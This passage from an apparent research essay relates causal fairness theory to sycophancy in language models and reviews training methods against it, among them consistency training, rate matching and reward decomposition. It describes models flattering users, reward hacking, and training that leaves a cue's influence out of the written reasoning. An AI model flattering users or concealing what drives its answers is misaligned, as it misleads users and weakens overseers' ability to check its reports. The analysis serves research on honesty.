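Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) criticizes path-specific methods using the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To test whether an employer treated him fairly, we need his white counterpart, Greg. Greg could attend the same school and have a 3.7, or a 3.9 if we correct for the gap between Black and white students there. Or he could attend a mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, if we correct for the national gap. Both gaps are real, but we can't determine from them which correction is fair.

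The essay also suggests that the method may be circular. We conclude that we labelled the paths correctly if the method's verdicts agree with our moral judgements, and we change the labels if they don't. Causal reasoning may then contribute nothing to the verdict.

Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement, and says that nobody should leave it to an automated procedure. The definition of counterfactual fairness takes that judgement as an input. Kasirzadeh and Smart criticise the approach, but they ask designers who use it to state what they take a category to be, whom they consulted, and what harm their choice could do.

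The charge of circularity seems too strong. A rule that we choose because it handles familiar cases well also applies to cases we haven't considered. The rule that a remark may influence an answer only through belief looked reasonable until we found that the self-persuading model satisfies it. Working out what the rule implied gave us a reason to change it.

Bayes' rule might seem to spare honesty this problem, since it determines how far a belief should move. It does settle more than any formula in fairness research, but not everything:

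| What the user reveals | What Bayes' rule settles | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How far a given track record should move the belief | Which track record applies |
| Confidence | How much extra weight to give confident users, if we know how often they are right | Whether to reward a tone that anyone can adopt |
| Values | How far they should count as evidence on a factual question | Whether the question is about facts or about what this user should do |
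| Distress | Whether it is evidence, for example that a symptom is severe | How gentle the reply should be and what it may leave for later |

Choosing a track record resembles finding Jamal's counterpart. Suppose a physician says that B is the correct answer to a question about two drugs taken together, and the model's log-odds for B start at $-1.5$, as in the lake example. Physicians might be right on 90% of medical questions, 80% of questions about drugs and 70% of questions about combinations of drugs. Depending on which figure we use, the model's belief in B should rise to 67%, 47% or 34%, so it should answer B only in the first case.

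Evidence can guide the choice here. The narrowest category with enough cases will often predict best, and we can check its predictions against what turns out to be true. We could not check in the same way whether Greg should have a 3.7 or a 3.9.

But accurate predictions can be unfair. Suppose that users who write in a regional dialect are right on 60% of the questions where they offer an opinion, and other users are right on 70%. Bayes' rule warrants a shift of 0.4 in log-odds for the dialect speakers and 0.8 for everyone else, so a model that follows the rule will give dialect speakers' opinions half the weight. A developer may reasonably have the model ignore dialect when it forms its beliefs. The model would lose some accuracy but would still state what it believes. Both models are honest in the narrow sense, so the developer can't use a theory of honesty to choose between them.

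The objection therefore applies to honesty, though to fewer questions than in fairness. Once we know how reliable a user is and have decided to use that information, the size of the warranted shift is a factual question. Whether to use it, and what to do with the resulting belief when the user is upset, are moral choices. The company that trains the model currently makes most of these choices, and users can make some themselves, for example by asking for blunt replies.

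### When a fair rule leaves everyone worse off

A rule can permit the right influences in principle and still lead to bad decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) proves that causal definitions of fairness have this problem under fairly mild conditions. Its main example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of applicants and sees each one's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both test scores and how well prepared applicants are.

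The people with a stake in admissions value an applicant with features $x$ at

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ belongs to the target group}],$$

where the target group is one that the college wants to admit more of and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight a person gives to diversity. Different people can have different values of $\lambda$. The theorem covers any set of stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants of the same race.

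An admissions policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder prefers. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are strongly Pareto dominated. The exceptions are negligible in a precise sense. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition they tested admitted fewer students from the target group and produced fewer graduates than the college could have achieved without the constraint.

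In that simulation, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score or race. A case with two groups, 0 and 1, and two scores, high and low, shows why. Let $d$ be the probability of admission. A high scorer in group 0 might have scored high or low as a member of group 1, with probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$. Fairness then requires

$$d(0, \text{high}) = p\, d(1, \text{high}) + (1 - p)\, d(1, \text{low}).$$

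Suppose no type of applicant has a better chance than high scorers in group 0. Their chance must be an average of the chances for the two types in group 1. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so both types in group 1 must have that same chance. The chance for low scorers in group 0 must also be an average of these two, so all four types have the same chance. The argument works whichever type we start with.

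This result depends on race affecting scores unpredictably. If changing an applicant's race always changed their score by the same number of points, the college could use a different cut-off for each group and remain fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. The result also doesn't apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages over broader groups of applicants, but the theorem on Pareto dominance usually does. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that colleges decide which outcomes they want, including diversity, and choose the policy that best achieves them.

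Silva replies that counterfactual fairness limits the information that a prediction may use, and that an institution can add other considerations when it turns predictions into decisions. He says that anyone who expects the constraint alone to produce an optimal allocation has "seriously misunderstood it". Another possible reply is that the stakeholders in the theorem care only about who gets in, so they don't include anyone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect a decision.

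The theorem has a close analogue for an assistant that may not use an informative opinion. Suppose it answers questions with two options. On half of them it is right 60% of the time, on the other half 95% of the time, and it knows which are which. Users offer an opinion on every question and are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the assistant's. An assistant that weighs opinions properly will follow the user on the harder questions and keep its own answer on the easier ones:

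| Assistant | Correct answers | Answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user's opinion | 77.5% | 66.5% |
| Weighs the opinion properly | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Always agrees | 80% | 100% |

Agreement corresponds to diversity in this comparison. The assistant that ignores opinions is both less accurate and less agreeable than the one that weighs them properly, so everyone who values accuracy will prefer the one that weighs them, however much they also value agreement. The assistant that ignores opinions is less accurate even than the one that always agrees. The limit on places has no counterpart here, because giving one user a correct answer doesn't prevent another from getting one, but the result doesn't depend on that limit.

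The objection about equal treatment regardless of merit also applies to honesty. Suppose patients describe their symptoms to an assistant and say whether they suspect flu or a cold. Those who suspect flu are more likely to mention aching muscles, so the opinion also affects the description. Suppose too that any patient might have described the symptoms in any of the possible ways had they suspected the other illness. If we forbid all influence of the opinion on the diagnosis, including influence through the description, then by the same argument as before, the assistant must diagnose flu with the same probability for every patient, whatever symptoms they report. It could avoid this if the opinion distorted the description predictably, for example if people who suspect flu always overstated their temperature by half a degree.

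Silva's reply works better for assistants than for colleges. The assistant could give an answer that ignores the user's opinion, state its confidence, and let the user combine that answer with their own opinion. A user who trusted the assistant on the easier questions and themselves on the harder ones would also be right 87.5% of the time. People who ask for a second opinion often want an independent answer, because one that included their own view would lead them to count that view twice. But the user has to know how reliable their own opinion is.

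The objection therefore defeats total invariance as a general rule for honest answers, but not a rule that lets an opinion influence the answer as evidence, with the proper weight. Removing the influence of pressure to agree doesn't reduce accuracy if the pressure carries no information and the model already weighs the evidence correctly. If the model gives evidence too little weight, removing that influence can increase its errors, as in the cases where Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy moved a model closer to the right probability. Training against sycophancy can therefore produce a worse assistant if it removes the influence of pressure without correcting the weight given to evidence.

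### Whether a statistical test would do as well

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness nearly restates demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If the causal definition only restated the statistical one, we could drop the graphs and counterfactuals and compare averages.

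They prove a result in each direction. A counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity if it rests on background factors that are independent of the protected attribute. And we can turn any prediction that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one, by the following steps:

1. Take a prediction $\hat Y'(x, a)$ that has the same distribution in every group.
2. Define a hidden background variable $u = \hat Y'(x, a)$.
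3. Let the new prediction be $u$ itself.

Changing the protected attribute in this model does not change $u$, so the prediction stays the same. Rosenblatt and Witter call the modification trivial and note that it relies on a causal model they chose themselves.

Silva objects that defining a quantity and calling it a background variable doesn't make it a cause of a person's features. A prediction is counterfactually fair only relative to a causal model, and the relevant model is the one that describes how people's features actually arise.

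His counterexample uses a score $X$ and two groups. Let $X_0$ be the score a person would have in group 0 and $X_1$ the score they would have in group 1. Each follows a bell curve, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The prediction is how far a person is above or below the average for their own group $A$:

$$\hat Y = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

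This prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity whatever $\rho$ is. Suppose someone in group 0 is 2 standard deviations above average. If they had been in group 1, their prediction would have followed a normal distribution with mean $2\rho$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. If $\rho = 1$, it would certainly have been 2, and the prediction is counterfactually fair. If $\rho = 0.5$, it would have averaged only 1. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would not reveal $\rho$, because no one's score can be observed in both groups.

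A counterfactually fair prediction can also violate demographic parity. It may use factors that influence the protected attribute, and its distribution can then differ between groups. Silva adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to demographic parity.

Rosenblatt and Witter describe demographic parity and counterfactual fairness as basically equivalent "across an entire population", but their experiments show that methods satisfying both can rank individuals differently. Three of the methods they used to predict law students' grades satisfied demographic parity and therefore, by their theorems, counterfactual fairness. One of the three ranked 40 Black men by predicted grade in a very different order from the other two.

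A model passes the sycophancy test that corresponds to demographic parity if it answers B equally often whichever lake the user favours. In logged conversations, a model can fail this test even if the user's opinion has no influence on it, because the same question can lead the user and the model to the same answer. Assigning opinions to users at random removes this problem.

Even with random assignment, a model can pass the test because changes in opposite directions cancel. A developer could guarantee a pass with a quota, letting the remark "I think it's B" affect the model freely but making it answer B only on the 35 questions out of every 100 where its log-odds for B are highest. The share of B answers would then be 35% with or without the remark. But if the remark affects some questions more than others, the sets of 35 chosen with and without it might have only 15 questions in common,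 and the remark would have changed 40 answers.

Although the missing correlation can never be measured in people, an experimenter can measure it in a model by comparing its answers to each question with and without the remark. A report on sycophancy that gives only average answer rates therefore leaves out information the experimenter could have collected.

Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is also a warning for research on a model's internal states. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict the model's answers from its activations and calls the classifier's output the model's belief. The answers and "beliefs" will then match almost perfectly, and every model will appear honest, including the one that promotes Lake Malawi to everyone. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of belief that doesn't come from the answer under test, such as the model's advice about cable.

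## Training a model to meet the requirement

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the answer with the highest expected rating sometimes differs from the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true.

### How a reward for approval creates the forbidden path

Suppose an answer earns a reward of $1-w$ for being correct and a further $w$ for agreeing with the user. The user says B, and after weighing this as evidence, the model gives B a probability of $p$. Answering B then earns $(1-w)p + w$ on average, and answering A earns $(1-w)(1-p)$. Answering B pays more when the odds of B are above $1-2w$. If $M$ is the log-odds of B, this means

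$$M + T > 0, \quad\text{where}\quad T = -\ln(1-2w).$$

This is the equation we wrote for the pleasing model in the first section. A weight of 43% on agreement produces that model's pull of 2, and a weight of 50% or more makes always agreeing optimal. The tendency to please can therefore arise without anyone intending it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark a decision and the utility it is meant to maximise. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable would sometimes change the decision. The paper proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it. More thorough training would not remove this kind of unfairness, because every optimal policy has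 it.

In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school applicants attend, and the school affects their later grades, while gender has no effect on grades. To find the possible response incentives, we delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful information. There can be a response incentive on an attribute if a path from it to the decision remains. The arrow from gender is deleted but the arrow from school stays, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender. The university could remove the incentive on race by withholding the applicant's school from the predictor.

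A reward for approval can create a response incentive on the user's remark, because the remark reveals which answer the user wants. A reward for correctness alone can create one too, because the remark is evidence about the lakes. In both cases every optimal policy may be counterfactually unfair with respect to the remark, although only the first reward encourages flattery. To separate the two cases, we would need to define response incentives for particular paths. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) left that to future work in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, as did Everitt and colleagues a year later.

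### Rewarding only the permitted effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the reward instead. They were concerned about agents that use part of the world as a means to an end, such as a recommendation system that makes its users' tastes more predictable in order to get more clicks. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. Let $Z$ be the delicate part, $a$ the agent's action and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent is trained to maximise

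$$U(a,\, Z(\bar a)),$$

which is the reward the action would earn if $Z$ were as it would have been under the default action.

In their toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If we compute the reward as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

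For a chatbot, $Z$ could be the user's pleasure at being agreed with, and $\bar a$ a noncommittal answer. Suppose agreement has a weight of 0.4, and consider the user who is right 62% of the time, whose remark should leave the model's belief in B at 27%. Under the ordinary reward, B earns 0.56 and A earns 0.44, so the model answers B. If we hold the user's pleasure fixed, it adds the same amount to both answers, so it no longer affects the choice. The rest of the reward is 0.16 for B and 0.44 for A, so the model answers A. The user's remark still counts as evidence under the new objective. For the user who is right 90% of the time, the model's belief in B is 67%, and the model answers B because the rest of the reward is 0.40 for B and 0.20 for A.

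To use this objective, a developer would have to know how much of each rating comes from pleasure, but a log of ratings contains only the totals. Holding pleasure fixed also isn't enough when users misjudge the answer. Someone who believes that Malawi is deeper will rate "Malawi" highly because they think it is correct, even if they don't care about being agreed with. The developer would need to know how that person would have rated the answer had they known the truth, or use raters who do know it.

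The developer also needs a baseline for $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or freezing $Z$ at its current value. Freezing would set the user's mood to what it was before they read the answer. Longer conversations are harder, because a pleased user may write a different next message. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time-step, so the developer would have to compute them in a simulation of the user, which requires further assumptions.

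Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulated recommendation system, the new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. A chatbot might likewise have learned to agree with people before anyone rated its answers. The objective would stop rewarding that habit but would penalise it only when it lowered the rest of the reward.

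### Training the model to ignore the remark

The methods researchers have tried on language models avoid modelling the user's approval. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to behave as though a cue were absent. The first trains the model to repeat, when the cue is present, the answer it gave to the same question without the cue. The second trains the model's activations at the end of the prompt, after the cue, to match those from the prompt without it.

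They tested the models on general knowledge questions for which the user suggested a wrong answer. These are results for three of their five models:

| Share of wrong suggestions resisted | Before | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

Accuracy on the same questions without suggestions changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

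Training on outputs enforces total invariance, the first of the four requirements. Training on activations goes further. If the activations at the end of the prompt are the same with and without the remark, the remark can't have changed any belief they represent. One of the method's example prompts contains the cue "A math expert usually answers (B)", which would be good evidence if it were true. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might generalise wrongly and ignore too much information. Their sycophancy test can't detect this, because all its suggestions are wrong and a model that ignores every suggestion gets the best score.

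Consistency training can also reinforce a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods, including these two, to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then also confirmed wrong answers. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced this sycophancy. The same methods more often reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

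Part of Africa and Mani's explanation is that some methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. They prove that this selection increases a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 60% of its answers and is always more confident when it agrees. If we pick the most confident of three answers, it will agree with the user 94% of the time. They also found that training a model on its own answers without selection accounts for much of the improvement in other faults, so selection isn't the whole explanation. Ordinary chatbots may also respond differently from models trained to confirm what users say.

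### Influence that disappears from the reasoning

Another drawback of training on outputs is that it teaches models that reason in writing not to mention the cue, whether or not the cue still influences them. The target answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose training only the final choice and leaving the reasoning unconstrained.

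For each question, they sample 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let $p$ be the share of responses with the cue that choose the suggested option, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share without it. $F_i$ is 1 if response $i$, which had the cue, chooses that option and 0 if not. Its reward is

$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(F_i - p).$$

If the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, each response with the cue receives $-0.21$ if it chooses that option and $+0.14$ if it doesn't. Once the two rates are equal, all the rewards are zero. Requiring equal rates is weaker than requiring invariance in every run, because it constrains only the rate for each question.

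Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B were trained with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on that cue and five others. On the five new cues, rate matching and output training reduced Llama's cue-following about equally, but only rate matching reduced GPT OSS's. The methods differed most on questions where the cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested option. After output training, both models mentioned the cue much less often on these questions, both for the training cue and on average across the new ones. Rate matching reduced GPT OSS's mentions of the training cue but did not significantly reduce either model's mentions of any new cue.

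If a model writes "the user suggested B, so I'll go with that", a reader can see the user's influence. Training on the model's outputs can turn this into an influence that bypasses the written reasoning, which would be harder to find when testing the requirements on causal paths.

Rate matching needs only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for output training, but it requires over 16,000 sampled responses. Imran and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still respond to good evidence. The cue was a plausible argument that the user had read somewhere, and the prompt told the model not to be biased by it, so a model trained to disregard it may learn to disregard arguments in general. The test questions were also so hard that Llama originally got only 13% right and GPT OSS 11%, and a model with such low accuracy should often give weight to a plausible argument.

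### Separate rewards for resisting and updating

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, reward both resistance and responsiveness. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over responses, $Q$ a question, $C$ a passage supporting one position, $C'$ a passage supporting the opposite one, and $P_j$ a claim of authority at level $j$. They require that

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C, Q) \ne \pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C', Q).$$

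The first condition is that authority does not affect the response when the passage stays the same, and the second is that changing the passage changes the response.

The training data consists of 800 groups of eight prompts, each group built around one question, covering mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. In the six pressured prompts, the user asserts the first position at three levels of authority, once with each passage. One passage supports the user and the other contradicts them. The prompts with the contradicting passage test both conditions at once, because the model has to resist the user and follow the passage. The remaining two prompts, one for each passage, leave out the user's claim and provide the responses used for comparison.

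The reward has five parts. A response scores higher if it

- does not contradict the unpressured response to the same passage;
- supports that response;
- takes the passage's side when the passage contradicts the user;
- neither hedges nor endorses the user's position;
- is factually correct, in mathematics and physics.

A separate language model estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another.

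On factual questions, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for staying faithful to the passage from 0.09 to 0.18, and the difference between its responses to opposite passages from 0.30 to 0.42. Its drift under pressure did not improve on these questions (0.030 before, 0.031 after), but roughly halved on questions of opinion. A separate test used wrong suggestions in a form not used in training. Sycophantic answers on this test fell by 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested, including a fall from 72% to 55% for Llama 3.1.

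Results from leaving out parts of the reward suggest that training can affect resistance to pressure and updating on passages separately. Without the first part, drift under pressure rose to 0.15 while the difference between opposite passages stayed at 0.41. Without the third part, drift barely changed but the difference fell to 0.24. This is encouraging given the evidence that models that resist users often resist good sources too. But small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The published results for Llama 3.1 after training are identical on all four measures for factual and opinion questions, and an intermediate score that averages probabilities is negative, which is impossible.

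The two conditions also don't ensure that the model gives evidence its proper weight. The second requires the response to change but doesn't require the change to be the right size. The two passages in each pair support opposite positions, so on a mathematical or physical question one passage must support a false position. Rewarding the model for following either passage may teach it to defer to whatever document it receives. A user's claim of expertise, by contrast, counts only as pressure. Mohsin and colleagues accept a user's pharmacological reasoning as evidence, but a model that met their first condition would give no weight to a doctor's opinion stated without reasons.

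### A causal model of the model's features

The CAUSM method of Li and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, starts from a causal graph of the network's internal features. Some features cause the correct answer, while others are only correlated with it and carry the user's preference. If $X_P$ is the part of the prompt that expresses the preference and $Z_C$ the causal features, the graph implies

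$$X_P \perp Y \mid Z_C.$$

Given the causal features $Z_C$, the answer is independent of the preference. This condition alone resembles the rule that permits influence only through belief. But the method also penalizes changes in prediction without holding $Z_C$ fixed, so it discourages influence through the causal features too.

Li and colleagues leave the network's original weights unchanged and learn a new weight for each attention head. They use the new weights to find the heads most related to sycophancy, then adjust the output of those heads when the model answers. This raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 40% to 48% on questions that test common misconceptions.

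Unlike the consistency experiments, this test included users who were right. There were four kinds of user remark, which endorsed or rejected either the correct answer or an incorrect one. Li and colleagues report the average over all four kinds and the result for the worst kind, which rose from 23% to 33%. Separate figures for each kind would have shown whether the model still benefited from correct suggestions. Higher average accuracy doesn't show this, because the model might have gained more from ignoring bad suggestions than it lost by ignoring good ones.

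### Does the model still update?

The methods differ in what they enforce and in whether anyone checked the model's response to good evidence afterwards:

| Method | What the training enforces | Updating on good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outputs or activations | The cue changes nothing | Not measured |
| Rate matching | The cue doesn't change how often the model chooses the suggested option | Not measured |
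| Reward decomposition | Claims of authority change nothing, but passages change the response | Measured for passages, and improved |
| CAUSM | The user's preference doesn't affect prediction of the target answer | Not measured separately |

None of these methods trains a model to give more weight to a reliable user than to an unreliable one. BASIL's fine-tuning used the same target whether or not the prompt included an opinion, and the inference-time clamp let the model keep updating on evidence only because someone wrote a reference prompt that kept that evidence.

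Rate matching might be the easiest to adapt, because Imran and colleagues allow any related prompt to serve as the reference. In the four-prompt experiment, the reference could be the prompt in which someone equally reliable asserts B to a judge with no preference. Training would then move the share of B answers towards 30.5% instead of 13.5%, which would remove the effect of the user's wish and keep that of the assertion.

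The model would still be as credulous as it is towards third parties. To correct that, a developer could train on prompts that state track records, like those in Yang and Yeung's benchmark, and compute the target with Bayes' rule instead of taking it from the model's own behaviour.
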